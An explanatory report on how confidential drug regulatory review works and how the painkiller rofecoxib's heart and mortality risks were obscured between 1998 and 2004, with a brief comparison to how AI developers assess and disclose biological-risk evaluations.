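# Drug safety failures that passed confidential regulatory review, and their lessons for assessing AI and biological risk

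## How medicines are reviewed in confidence, and how AI models are assessed for biological risk

A new medicine reaches patients only after a government regulator has reviewed the evidence on it, most of which outsiders cannot see. This is called confidential review. The regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) in Britain. The sponsor, the company that develops a drug and submits the data on it, runs or pays for most of the studies. Four drugs that passed confidential review later caused serious harm, or in one disputed case may have done so: the painkiller rofecoxib, the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, and two experimental compounds, TGN1412 and BIA 10-2474, that made healthy volunteers gravely ill. These cases are relevant to AI because companies that build AI models now test whether their products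 could help someone cause biological harm, and they also keep some of the results private.

To judge whether a regulator had all the data and overlooked the harm, as people often suggest in these cases, one has to know what a regulator receives. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) describes drug regulation as combining two powers. The regulator makes the firm run experiments before it sells anything, and it can veto the product based on the results, both before the first trial in people and before sale.

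### Permission to start a trial

In the United States, the sponsor first files an investigational new drug application, or IND. The federal rules (eCFR) list its contents: a plan for the coming year, a protocol for each study, details of manufacture, the animal and laboratory work, and a summary of any earlier use in people. For each toxicology study that mainly supports the safety of the trial, the sponsor must supply a full tabulation of the data. The file normally also holds the investigator's brochure, in which the sponsor summarises what it knows about the drug and what risks it expects. Trial doctors and ethics committees also use this brochure. The sponsor is expected to use "considerable discretion" over how much goes into each section, and the safety argument in the file is the sponsor's own conclusion that the trial is reasonably safe.

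The trial may then begin after 30 days unless the FDA orders a clinical hold. For an early trial, the main grounds for a hold are an unreasonable and significant risk to volunteers, unqualified investigators, a misleading or materially incomplete brochure, or too little information to assess the risk. The last ground allows the FDA to stop a trial without proving that the drug is dangerous. An ethics committee must also approve the trial.

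In Britain, too, both the medicines regulator (the MHRA) and an ethics committee review a proposed trial. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the MHRA received a valid application for the TGN1412 trial on 23 December 2005 and the last of its assessors reported on 24 January 2006, while the ethics committee's review ran from 4 January to 14 February. Both bodies can approve a trial on the basis of a single safety assessment. In 2006, health service ethics committees were advised that they could generally rely on the MHRA to assess safety and need not seek their own expert opinion.

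Outsiders see almost none of this review process. The FDA will not disclose even that an investigational new drug application (IND) exists unless someone has already made it public. The MHRA released the TGN1412 file only after the trial had gone wrong, and it blanked out some of the biological rationale, some planned measurements and the assessors' names.

The American process may get faster. In September 2026 the FDA (2026) opened a pilot, hoping to find and fix problems sooner. Its staff review parts of an application as they arrive, before the 30 days start, and outside research institutions help the sponsor prepare those parts. Because these institutions are the sponsor's partners, they are not an independent check.

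### Permission to sell

The second file is far larger. eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA* requires a new drug application to report every investigation the applicant sponsored and any other relevant information it has obtained from any source, published or not. The application includes tables of data on each patient in each controlled trial. It also includes the case report form, the trial doctors' record of a patient, for everyone who died, or who dropped out because of an adverse event, whether or not anyone blamed the drug. The applicant must send a safety update four months after filing.

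The FDA therefore sees much more than any outside reader, but not everything. The sponsor may leave out tables that the agency agrees in advance are irrelevant. It submits case report forms for patients who finished a trial without incident only if the agency requests them. For an unfinished trial, it may submit just the protocol and a brief note on results so far. Carpenter also observes that a sponsor can have access to parts of late-stage trial records that the regulator lacks.

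Specialists review the file in parallel. The company binds the chemistry, toxicology, clinical and statistical sections separately for them, and each reviewer can consult a complete archival copy for information outside their own section. Outside experts on an advisory committee may receive the summary. The AI Now Institute, an AI policy research group, notes that FDA staff also run their own analyses of the company's data and sometimes reach conclusions that contradict the company's.

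The FDA aims to decide 90% of standard applications for new active ingredients within 10 months of the filing date, which falls 60 days after submission. For priority drugs, the target is six months, according to the GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress. According to RAPS's *Former OND head criticizes CNPV program*, a voucher scheme promised some sponsors a review in one or two months, a timeline that a former head of the FDA's drug-review office called almost an insult to the reviewers. The scheme's status is unclear. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, found that the agency had awarded no vouchers since May 2026, though the US health department maintains that the pilot continues.

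The FDA reviews medicines in confidence mainly for commercial reasons. The law firm Finnegan (2022) lists two kinds of information that the FDA protects: trade secrets, such as a formula or a manufacturing process, and business data that companies customarily keep strictly confidential. A competitor with the whole file could save itself years of work. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *Transparency So Radical It Overlooks Law and Tradition*, the FDA has long treated every part of an unapproved application as confidential, including the letter that explains a refusal. As a result, when the FDA asks for a new trial, the public does not learn of it about 40% of the time. In September 2025 the FDA promised to publish refusal letters promptly, with trade secrets removed. Liu (2026) reports in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*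 that it seemed to have stopped by November 2026.

After approving a drug, a regulator can still ask for new warnings on the label, require further trials or take the drug off the market.

### The statistics behind the decisions

In an invented trial, 1,000 people receive a new drug and 1,000 receive a placebo. Over a year, 20 people in the drug group and 10 in the placebo group have heart attacks. The **relative risk** is the ratio of the two proportions, 2% to 1%, or 2. The absolute increase is one extra heart attack per hundred people, though doubling the risk of a very rare event would add far fewer. A **hazard ratio** compares how fast heart attacks occur in each group among people who have not yet had one, rather than the total number. It accounts for timing and can include data from people who leave the trial early. A single hazard ratio works best when the ratio stays roughly constant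 over time. If a drug does harm only after a year of use, including the first year brings the hazard ratio closer to 1.

The difference between twenty and ten could be due to luck. A 95% **confidence interval** is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated trials. For the risk ratio here, it runs from about 0.94 to 4.25. Since that range includes 1, which means no difference, the result is by convention not statistically significant. The range also includes a fourfold risk, so the result doesn't show that the drug is safe, though readers often take it that way. With ten times as many people and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to about 1.6 to 2.5, and luck would be a poor explanation.

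**Statistical power** is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The invented trial has a power of about 45% for a true doubling from 1% to 2%, so it would miss the doubling more often than not. Reaching the customary 80% would require about 2,300 people in each group. Sponsors usually choose a trial's size to show a drug's benefit, and a trial of that size can be much too small to detect an uncommon harm.

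Trials can be smaller and shorter if they use a **surrogate endpoint**, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Blood sugar is one example. It changes within weeks, while the heart disease and kidney failure that diabetes causes take years to develop. But a drug can improve the surrogate measurement while harming the patient in a way that the measurement doesn't detect.

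Analysts must also decide which participants and events to count. An **intention-to-treat analysis** counts all participants in the group they were assigned to, including those who stopped taking the drug. An **on-treatment analysis** counts only events that occur during treatment or shortly after it, such as within two weeks. If a man stops taking the drug because of chest pain and has a heart attack a month later, only the intention-to-treat analysis counts the heart attack. Either method can obscure harm. If many people stop early and the harm fades quickly, an intention-to-treat analysis dilutes it by including months when they weren't taking the drug. An on-treatment analysis can miss harm that builds up slowly or outlasts treatment.

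Some trials are designed to show only that a new drug is not much worse than an existing treatment. In these **non-inferiority** trials, researchers set a margin in advance, such as a hazard ratio of 1.3, and the trial succeeds if the whole confidence interval lies below it. An interval of 0.8 to 1.25 would pass, even though it is consistent with a 25% increase in risk. Running a trial poorly can help a drug pass, because the two groups look more alike when patients stop taking their pills or switch treatments.

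### What it means to see no events

Early trials often end with no serious harm at all, and simple arithmetic shows how little that can prove. If each person has the same chance *p* of being harmed, the chance that *n* people all escape is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% level, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

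When *n* is large, this comes very close to 3 divided by *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| People treated, none harmed | Highest compatible rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 50% (too few people for the shortcut) |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

According to the Royal Statistical Society, each group of eight volunteers in the TGN1412 trial was to have six on the drug and two on placebo, and the application for ethical approval stated that the total of 32 did not rest on a formal statistical assessment. Even if all six volunteers given the drug in the first group had stayed well, the drug could still have been one that injures more than a third of the people who take it. The largest trials before approval usually have several hundred to several thousand participants, so a harm that affects one person in 5,000 will often not appear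 in them.

The formula uses only the count. Animal studies and experience with similar drugs can justify more confidence than the 39% alone does, but that extra confidence depends on how reliable those other data are.

### How developers test AI models for biological risk

An AI-bio assessment tests whether an AI model could help someone cause biological harm. The simplest kind is a knowledge test, a set of questions about biology or laboratory practice with known answers. In an agent task, the model carries out a job with many steps, often using software tools. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without the model, much as a drug trial compares treatment with placebo. Developers run many of these tests themselves under their own published safety frameworks, and outside evaluators and government bodies run others. The public usually gets a summary in a model report,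 the developer's account of a model and its safety tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an association of AI developers, proposes three levels of disclosure. Research questions, general methods, main findings and limitations would normally be public. Detailed methods and fully specified threat models would go only to trusted experts and agencies, and specific weaknesses in a model only to those who need to act on them. Unlike in medicine, the main reason for confidentiality is that a detailed report could teach or attract someone who wants to do harm, though commercial secrecy also plays some part. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted to publish details of elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability during a test, but there was too little agreement to put them in the public tier. Some experts also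 want more openness whenever a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since outsiders need the details to check the claim.

### Four questions for each drug

Saying that a regulator "missed" a harm can mean one of four things. The evidence may not have been in the file, either because no study could have revealed the danger or because the sponsor held the data back. In that case, more careful reading would not have helped. The evidence may have been in the file, but nobody analysed it in a way that could show the harm. Even when a trial's data include every heart attack, the pattern can stay hidden if the analysis counts only those within a short window or the trial has too few patients. The analysis may have been adequate, but nobody noticed the signal, a pattern that suggests a harm without establishing it. Or a reviewer, a company scientist or an outsider may have noticed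 the signal, but no warning reached the person who had the power at that moment to hold the trial, refuse approval or change the label, or it arrived in a form that person could not act on.

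## Rofecoxib: a heart-attack signal explained away, 1998 to 2002

Merck sold rofecoxib (Vioxx) as a painkiller that was gentler on the stomach than older drugs. The FDA approved it in May 1999, when a large trial had been running for only four months and nobody had its results. In March 2000, the results showed five times as many heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib as among patients on naproxen, an older painkiller, but the label did not mention this until April 2002. Later accounts often confuse the order of these events. The review article *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, for example, wrongly treats the trial as the data on which the FDA approved the drug. Because the trial results came after approval, anyone judging the FDA has to use different evidence for 1999 than for the two years after March 2000.

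### Sparing the stomach, and the possible cost

Aspirin, ibuprofen and naproxen are nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, or NSAIDs. They relieve pain by blocking cyclooxygenase (COX), an enzyme the body uses to make signalling chemicals called prostaglandins. The enzyme has two main forms. COX-1 is always active in the stomach lining, where its products protect against acid. COX-2 appears mostly where tissue is inflamed. These older drugs block both forms, so they also weaken the stomach's defences, and some patients develop ulcers or bleed. Rofecoxib is a selective COX-2 inhibitor, which means it blocks COX-2 and barely affects COX-1.

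The same enzymes help to control clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, contain only COX-1. They use it to make thromboxane, which causes platelets to stick together and blood vessels to narrow. Prostacyclin, another COX product, does the opposite. Shortly before Merck finished its main arthritis trials, researchers found that selective COX-2 inhibitors reduced the amount of a prostacyclin breakdown product in people's urine by 50 to 70%, according to Merck's briefing file for FDA advisers, *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005). Older NSAIDs reduced it about as much, but they also reduced thromboxane. Rofecoxib did not, so it might shift the balance toward clotting.

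This was only a hypothesis, because the urine measurements could not show whether the missing prostacyclin came from the arteries or from elsewhere, such as the lungs. In later experiments by Merck scientists, the arteries of rabbits and dogs seemed to make prostacyclin with COX-1. In a monkey experiment with about ten animals in each group, rofecoxib did not make injured arteries clot faster. Still, Merck took the idea seriously enough in 1998 to analyse heart events in its application, which also contained the urine data, and to set up a procedure for classifying such events in future trials. The company and the FDA both knew of a specific way the drug might cause heart attacks before anyone saw an excess of them.

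### What the FDA had in May 1999

Merck applied for approval of rofecoxib in November 1998, and the FDA gave the drug a six-month priority review because it might cause less stomach bleeding. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, defended the decision before the US Senate in 2004. Kweder said the safety data covered about 5,000 patients on rofecoxib and did not show an increased risk of heart attack or stroke.

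Merck's analysis of heart events found no significant increase in risk with rofecoxib compared with placebo, but it had too little data to reliably detect one. It drew on eight trials in osteoarthritis, the common wear-and-tear form of arthritis. In the placebo comparison, 2,253 people took rofecoxib and 711 took placebo, most of them for only weeks. This amounted to 516 patient-years on the drug and 156 on placebo, where one patient-year is one person treated for a year. Fourteen people on rofecoxib and four on placebo had a serious clotting event such as a heart attack or stroke. Allowing for exposure, the relative risk was 1.06, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 3.23. The results were therefore consistent with anything from a cut in risk of about two-thirds to roughly a tripling. If the drug had doubled the risk, a comparison of this size would have had roughly one chance in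 four of detecting it.

In the larger comparison, with older NSAIDs, the relative risk was 0.92, with an interval from 0.50 to 1.67. It included eight heart attacks on rofecoxib and three on the other drugs. But fewer than 1,200 of its 3,357 rofecoxib patients were still under observation at six months. Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman who obtained FDA and Merck documents, reported that fewer than 300 patients in the pre-approval trials took a high dose, 50 mg a day, for more than six months (Waxman (2005), in *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians*).

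*The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it* (Karha and Topol, 2004), a critical commentary by two cardiologists, describes the tra patients as being at low risk of heart disease. This is somewhat overstated, since about one in five had at least two risk factors for coronary disease or a history of diseased arteries. The trials' weakness was that they were too short and had too few patients.

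Merck also recorded harm less carefully than benefit in these trials. For ulcers and bleeds, it had a panel of outside experts review every possible case without knowing which drug the patient had taken, a process called adjudication. For heart attacks and strokes, it relied on the trial doctors' reports. Merck began to adjudicate clotting events only in the second half of 1998, after the main phase of the trials had ended.

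The FDA's medical reviewers noticed the problem but wrote that they could draw few meaningful conclusions from a small number of events at varying doses and lengths of treatment, according to The Pink Sheet Daily's *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Raised Concerns During Original NDA Review*. They said more studies were needed. In April 1999, an advisory committee judged that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks. The FDA approved it the following month.

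Approval was defensible on this evidence, because bleeding ulcers kill people, the danger to the heart was theoretical, and the trials had shown no sign of it. It was harder to defend letting the drug reach a mass market with no trial under way that was designed to answer the reviewers' question, since the large trial then in progress was studying the drug's effects on the stomach.

### The VIGOR trial

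Merck wanted the FDA to remove the standard NSAID stomach warning from rofecoxib's label. To support the request, it ran the VIGOR trial (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research) from January 1999 to March 2000. Doctors at 301 sites enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Of these, 4,047 were randomly assigned to take 50 mg of rofecoxib a day and 4,029 to take 500 mg of naproxen twice a day. They stayed in the trial for a median of nine months. Merck, in consultation with the FDA, chose a rofecoxib dose twice the highest approved for long-term use to make the test of stomach safety more demanding.

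Two choices in VIGOR's design suited its study of stomach damage but made its heart findings hard to interpret. The trial had no placebo group because, as Kweder explained, people with untreated rheumatoid arthritis would have suffered and dropped out. It also excluded people taking low-dose aspirin to protect their hearts, because aspirin damages the stomach.

These were the final confirmed results, taken from Merck's file and from the FDA's statistical reviewer, Li, in *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee*:

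| Patients with at least one event | Rofecoxib (4,047) | Naproxen (4,029) |
|---|---|---|
| Ulcer, perforation or bleed | 56 | 121 |
| The same, with serious complications | 16 | 37 |
| Any serious clotting event | 45 | 19 |
| Heart attack | 20 | 4 |
| Stroke caused by a clot | 9 | 8 |
| Sudden cardiac death | 3 | 4 |
| Death from any cause | 22 | 15 |

Rofecoxib more than halved the rate of stomach events, as Merck had hoped. But patients taking it had serious clotting events at 2.38 times the rate of the comparison group (confidence interval 1.39 to 4.00), and heart attacks made up most of the difference. A doctor prescribing the drug to avoid a dangerous bleed would have wanted both absolute differences: the rofecoxib group had 21 fewer patients with complicated stomach events and 26 more with serious clotting events.

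Both Merck's file and Li describe a prespecified process for adjudicating heart events in VIGOR, though Karha and Topol wrongly write that there was none. But Merck planned to pool the adjudicated events from many trials and not to analyse any single trial on its own. VIGOR's safety monitoring board, which watched the trial's results for danger while it ran, asked for a separate analysis. Without that request, the larger and more varied pool of data might have hidden VIGOR's excess of heart events.

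### Three heart attacks missing from the published paper

Merck announced the preliminary results in a press release on 27 March 2000, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the full paper that November. The paper reported 17 of the 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib. It presented the difference between the drugs as a lower rate on naproxen rather than a higher rate on rofecoxib.

The three heart attacks were missing from the paper because Merck stopped counting heart events about a month before it stopped counting stomach events. During that last month, an ulcer in a naproxen patient counted in rofecoxib's favour, but a heart attack in a rofecoxib patient did not count.

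Including the three omitted heart attacks raises the total only modestly, from 17 against 4 to 20 against 4. It matters more for the paper's suggestion that the excess was largely confined to people who should have been taking aspirin for existing heart disease, because all three patients were outside that group. Among the remaining patients, the count rises from 9 against 4 to 12 against 4, a threefold difference that falls just short of statistical significance.

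In December 2005 the journal's editors published an expression of concern, a formal notice that readers should doubt part of a paper. A memorandum disclosed in lawsuits against Merck showed that at least two of the paper's authors knew of the three heart attacks more than four months before publication. Merck replied that it had fixed the cut-off date in advance and had learned of the heart attacks too late to include them. The editors answered in 2006 that the company had chosen the date shortly before the trial ended, and that no sound trial would use an earlier cut-off for harms than for benefits.

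The editors' point about design is hard to dispute, but Merck did not conceal these heart attacks from the regulator. It sent the FDA the final counts in October 2000, a month before the paper appeared, and the FDA posted them online for its advisory meeting the following February. Berman (2021) asks why the journal's own review had not flagged the danger. The reviewers could assess only the numbers in the manuscript. But the journal took almost five years to warn its readers about a discrepancy that anyone could have found by comparing the paper with the FDA's website.

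### Could naproxen have protected the heart?

Without a placebo group, VIGOR could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck argued that naproxen prevented them. One way to test this argument is to calculate how protective naproxen would have had to be to explain the difference between the two groups.

Suppose that rofecoxib had no effect on the heart at all. If *R* is the rate of events on rofecoxib divided by the rate on naproxen, naproxen must have prevented this share of them:

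1 − 1/*R*

For heart attacks, *R* was 5, so naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of them. For all serious clotting events, *R* was 2.38, so it would have had to prevent 58%. Merck preferred a combined count, mainly of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from vascular causes, because researchers who study aspirin commonly use it. On that count, naproxen would have had to prevent 49%, about twice the 25% reduction that a large meta-analysis of aspirin and similar drugs had found on the same measure.

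Merck had answers to this. The confidence interval around the 49% ran from 9% to 71%, so it included 25%. Aspirin also has a larger effect in people at high risk. The same meta-analysis found a 37% reduction in people with coronary disease and about 50% in those with unstable angina. Rheumatoid arthritis is an inflammatory disease, and in another aspirin trial, heart attacks fell by 14% in the participants with the least inflammation and by 56% in those with the most. The heart-attack figure is also uncertain. There were only 24 heart attacks in total, so the interval for *R* runs from roughly 1.7 to 15. At the lower end, naproxen would have needed to prevent about 40% of heart attacks.

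Laboratory evidence also suggested that naproxen acts on platelets much as aspirin does. In a six-day comparison that Merck ran with outside researchers, naproxen blocked more than 90% of platelet thromboxane production from one dose to the next. Ibuprofen reached that level only briefly, and diclofenac did not reach it. In VIGOR, patients on naproxen had about twice as much bruising and 3.5 times as many nosebleeds as patients on rofecoxib. Flurbiprofen, another NSAID with strong effects on platelets, had cut further heart attacks by 71% in a trial of 464 people who had just been treated for one.

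But nobody had tested naproxen against placebo for preventing heart attacks. Merck inferred a large clinical benefit from platelet measurements, a surrogate endpoint, and from trials of other drugs in other kinds of patient. Karha and Topol point out that researchers at Vanderbilt University later looked for the effect in the records of 378,776 people on Tennessee's Medicaid programme and could confirm only mild protection.

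Merck's best evidence came from comparisons with placebo. Interim results from two trials in people with memory loss or early Alzheimer's disease showed no excess of clotting events on 25 mg of rofecoxib. When Merck pooled its trials of over 28,000 patients in September 2000, the relative risk against placebo was 0.84, with a confidence interval from 0.51 to 1.38. These figures made it unlikely that the 25 mg dose, over the periods studied so far, raised the risk as much as the VIGOR comparison suggested, but they did not rule out an increase of a third.

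They also left open the question of dose, since VIGOR had used 50 mg. In the six trials that had tested both doses, Merck found that 11 patients had events in 846 patient-years on 50 mg, and 6 had events in 928 patient-years on 25 mg. The rate was twice as high on the larger dose. Merck concluded that the data gave no evidence of a dose relationship. That was true only in the narrow sense that chance could explain the difference between so few events, and an observed doubling was still a poor basis for reassurance.

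People in the debate also treated naproxen's protection and rofecoxib's harm as rival explanations, although both could be true. Naproxen may have accounted for part of the gap in VIGOR, but it cannot have accounted for all of it. If naproxen cut events by 25%, as aspirin does, then on Merck's own preferred measure rofecoxib would still have raised the rate of events by about 47%, and doctors were prescribing it to millions of people. The FDA's *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, by Jenkins and Seligman, later concluded that rofecoxib and the other two approved drugs of its type increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events compared with placebo.

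### The advisory meeting and the outside reanalysis

The FDA took VIGOR to its Arthritis Advisory Committee on 8 February 2001. According to Waxman, FDA staff told the committee that heart attacks also tended to be more common on rofecoxib in ADVANTAGE, a 12-week comparison with naproxen in over 5,500 people with osteoarthritis. They added that two smaller trials, 085 and 090, seemed to follow the VIGOR pattern. Both compared rofecoxib with nabumetone, which Merck did not credit with protecting the heart, so an excess in those trials would have counted against the naproxen explanation. But the evidence from them was thin, and Li left both out of the statistical review because they were short, used low doses and were too small to assess heart risk.

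FDA statisticians also disagreed with Merck about whether the hazard ratio in VIGOR changed over the year. Merck ran several tests and found no significant change, though it admitted that the tests had limited power. The FDA thought that events between months 8 and 12 cast doubt on a constant ratio. If the ratio did rise, VIGOR's average understated the danger of long-term use.

The committee decided that VIGOR alone could not show which drug was responsible. That was a fair reading of the trial, but the committee then advised the FDA to put the heart data on the label and let doctors interpret them, without saying how seriously to take the signal.

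The FDA had posted its briefing documents for the meeting online, which allowed outsiders to analyze the data themselves. In August 2001 Debabrata Mukherjee, Steven Nissen and Eric Topol of the Cleveland Clinic published an analysis in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They reported the full VIGOR result for clotting events. They also calculated, as Karha and Topol recount, that patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks at a rate of 0.74% a year, compared with 0.52% among people on placebo in heart-disease prevention trials. This second comparison is weak because the two groups were not randomly assigned from the same population. The 0.74% rate matches VIGOR's 20 heart attacks in 2,697 patient-years, so it describes people with rheumatoid arthritis, who have more heart disease than average even without the drug. The analysis could not prove that rofecoxib was to blame, and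 they did not say it had. They urged caution in patients at risk of heart disease and called for a trial designed to settle the question.

Others later used the same route. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a 2002 analysis that combined FDA reports with previously unpublished VIGOR data and found a significant increase in serious clotting events. Such openness was unusual for a confidential review, and it came about because the FDA had chosen to hold a public meeting. Outsiders had no such access to the negotiations over the label.

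### Two years to change a label

The FDA approved a new label on 11 April 2002, more than two years after Merck announced the VIGOR results. The advisory meeting came ten and a half months after the announcement. In April 2001 the FDA asked Merck for updated safety analyses, which arrived in July, and by mid-October the FDA had drafted a warning. Negotiations over the wording took another six months. The FDA was therefore still reviewing the data for most of the delay, and Merck's resistance explains only the last quarter of it.

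In its draft label, the FDA told doctors to use rofecoxib with caution in people at risk of heart attacks, and stated that the heart-attack risk in VIGOR was five times as high on the drug. According to Waxman, Merck wanted this information moved from the "warnings" section to the less prominent "precautions" section, and wanted the Alzheimer's results included. The FDA preferred to wait until those trials had finished, and also asked for a graph showing how the risk in VIGOR had grown with time. At the time, the law required the agency and the company to agree on label changes, and the FDA gave way on all of these points. The final label listed the heart data as a precaution, omitted the graph and described the significance of the findings as "unknown". However, the FDA kept out Merck's pooled pre-approval data, which it considered too mixed to be informative, and the label advised against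 long-term use of 50 mg.

At a press conference the next day, Merck suggested that the placebo data on the label made the new precaution less worrying, according to Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *Vioxx CV Precaution Mitigated By Data Showing Similar Placebo CV Risk* (2002).

In the meantime doctors heard mainly from Merck. A month after the VIGOR announcement, the company gave its sales representatives a "Cardiovascular Card" to show to doctors who asked about heart attacks. The card left out VIGOR and used the pre-approval trials, putting deaths from cardiovascular causes at 0.1 per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib and 0.8 on other NSAIDs. It gave no numbers of deaths, and it seems to have counted each of 3,595 patients as a full year of experience, though they had taken the drug for an average of five and a half months. An FDA medical reviewer told congressional staff in 2005 that the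 relevance of those trials to heart safety was "nonexistent". The day after the advisory committee recommended telling doctors about VIGOR, Merck instructed its representatives not to raise the subject. Waxman, a politician preparing for a hearing, selected the documents in his memorandum, but the instructions he quotes are Merck's own. He acknowledged that he could not say whether other companies behaved better.

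The FDA objected to some of this in a warning letter to Merck in September 2001. It called the title of one press release, which claimed the drug had a favourable heart-safety record, "simply incomprehensible" in light of VIGOR. At the time, the drug's label still did not mention the trial.

Merck's defence of its conduct is stronger on disclosure to regulators than on marketing. In the month it first saw the results, it informed the FDA, its trial doctors and ethics committees, and changed the consent forms in its other trials. In June 2000 it sent the FDA a draft label that included the heart data, and it updated its pooled analysis as trials ended. Kweder maintained that the FDA had worked "actively and vigorously" to inform doctors and to study the risk. Karha and Topol blame both Merck and the FDA. They argue that the FDA should have required a trial in people with heart disease, and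 that waiting for more data was "too little too late".

The trials in the FDA's files in 1999 were too small and short to contain a clear pattern of heart attacks, so the agency did not overlook one. But it failed to insist on the larger study that its own reviewers had said was needed. From 2000 the evidence was in the files, and FDA staff analysed it, recognised the signal and doubted Merck's explanation. The agency could have issued a public advisory, which, unlike a label, did not need Merck's agreement. That would have told doctors about the 20 heart attacks without the agency first having to decide which drug had caused them.

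A dedicated heart trial might have settled the cause. Merck considered one in people with unstable coronary disease but rejected it, partly because such patients would all need aspirin, which might mask any harm. It decided instead to combine heart events from placebo-controlled trials that tested rofecoxib against colon polyps and cancer. The first of these trials had begun enrolling patients in February 2000, a month before the VIGOR results arrived.

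## Rofecoxib: how analysis choices obscured deaths, 2001 to 2004

While Merck waited for the polyp trials, it had placebo-controlled data from trials testing whether rofecoxib could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease in older people. The interim results showed no excess of clotting events and were Merck's best evidence that the drug was safe for the heart. But by April 2001 a Merck statistician had calculated that people taking rofecoxib in these trials were dying at about three times the rate of those taking placebo. Merck reported the deaths to the FDA three months later but did not include that calculation.

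### Deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

Three trials compared 25 mg of rofecoxib a day with placebo. Study 078 enrolled 1,457 people over 65 with mild cognitive impairment and ran for up to four years. Study 091 enrolled 692 people with probable or possible Alzheimer's disease and lasted a year. Merck stopped the third, study 126, in March 2001 because study 091 had shown no benefit, and never published the details.

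Psaty and Kronmal (2008), in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, used documents from lawsuits against Merck to work out what the company knew. Kronmal had been a paid expert for the plaintiffs, which is a reason to treat the paper's judgements with care, but the key figures come from Merck's own memoranda and data files.

The table gives four counts of deaths in studies 078 and 091. Merck gave no ratios with its figures for July 2001 and June 2003, so the ratios shown for those dates are simple divisions of its numbers.

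| Count | Rofecoxib | Placebo | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck's internal intention-to-treat analysis, April 2001 | 34 | 12 | 2.99 (1.55 to 5.77) |
| Merck's report to the FDA, July 2001 | 29 | 17 | 1.72 (0.95 to 3.11) |
| Merck's final on-treatment count, June 2003 | 36 | 19 | 2.14 (1.23 to 3.73) |
| Kronmal's intention-to-treat analysis of all the data | 57 | 29 | 2.13 (1.36 to 3.33) |

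Between April and July 2001, the excess of deaths on rofecoxib over placebo shrank from 22 to 12, few enough for chance to be a possible explanation. Psaty and Kronmal mainly blame on-treatment counting, which fits study 078 but not study 091. In study 078, Merck left out deaths that occurred more than 14 days after a patient stopped the drug, and the count fell from 21 to 15 on rofecoxib but stayed at 9 on placebo. In study 091, Merck added deaths from the three months after the trial's main year, and the count rose from 13 to 14 on rofecoxib and from 3 to 8 on placebo. Either rule could be defended on its own, but Merck used a narrow window in one trial and a wide one in the other, and both choices made rofecoxib look less dangerous.

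By the end, the two methods gave almost the same ratio, so an on-treatment analysis could show the excess deaths. The delay came from the particular counts Merck sent in 2001, when there were still few deaths.

### What the FDA asked, and what Merck replied

Even these milder figures worried the FDA, which wrote to Merck on 5 December 2001 about the excess of deaths, citing a p-value of 0.026. A **p-value** is the chance of a difference at least that large if the drug had no effect, and values below 0.05 are conventionally considered statistically significant. The FDA asked whether the trials' safety monitoring board and ethics committees knew about the deaths, and whether they had commented on the ethics of continuing study 078.

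Merck answered that study 078 had no safety monitoring board. It had not told the ethics committees at the trial sites because it did not believe there was a safety issue, and it described the results as "small numeric differences" that were most consistent with chance. Yet chance was a poor explanation for the combined results of all three trials, which Merck had circulated in slides for an internal meeting that November. In the slides, the relative risk of death was 2.43 while patients were taking the drug (p = 0.015) and 2.56 in the intention-to-treat analysis (p = 0.001).

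Merck gave the FDA the intention-to-treat data in 2003, without detailed analysis or comment. Study 078 had continued, and in 2002 Merck asked its participants to consent to an extension. During the additional follow-up, another 20 people died in the rofecoxib group and another 12 in the placebo group. Over the whole trial, doctors diagnosed Alzheimer's disease at a 46% higher rate in the rofecoxib group than in the placebo group. Psaty and Kronmal believe that a monitoring board would have stopped the trial early, which seems likely because the drug had shown no benefit to weigh against the deaths.

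The FDA had seen the signal, asked the right question, and learned that no independent group was monitoring the trial. It had the power to halt the trial, but the trial continued.

Two papers in medical journals reported the results in 2004 and 2005. They gave the numbers of deaths but no statistical tests of them, and both concluded that patients had generally tolerated rofecoxib well.

### Merck's defence of the trials

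Merck disputed this account. In a 2008 press release, it said it had given the FDA complete data on deaths and that the journal had not let it respond before publication. In a letter to a Swedish medical journal, Merck said it had told the FDA in July 2001 that it was still collecting data on deaths after treatment and would submit them with the final reports. It did submit them then, but it already had an analysis that included some of those deaths, and the FDA needed that analysis while people were still enrolled.

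Merck's strongest argument was that no other large group of rofecoxib trials showed an excess of deaths. In the osteoarthritis trials, the death rate was significantly lower on rofecoxib than on older painkillers, although this was based on only 13 deaths. Merck also wrote that much of the excess in the Alzheimer's trials came from causes unrelated to the drug, such as car accidents, electrocutions and infections. But Kronmal attributed 21 deaths on rofecoxib and 6 on placebo to heart disease, while cancer deaths were almost equal, at 12 and 11. Merck's outside experts, who considered only confirmed clotting events in patients on treatment, counted 11 deaths on rofecoxib and 5 on placebo.

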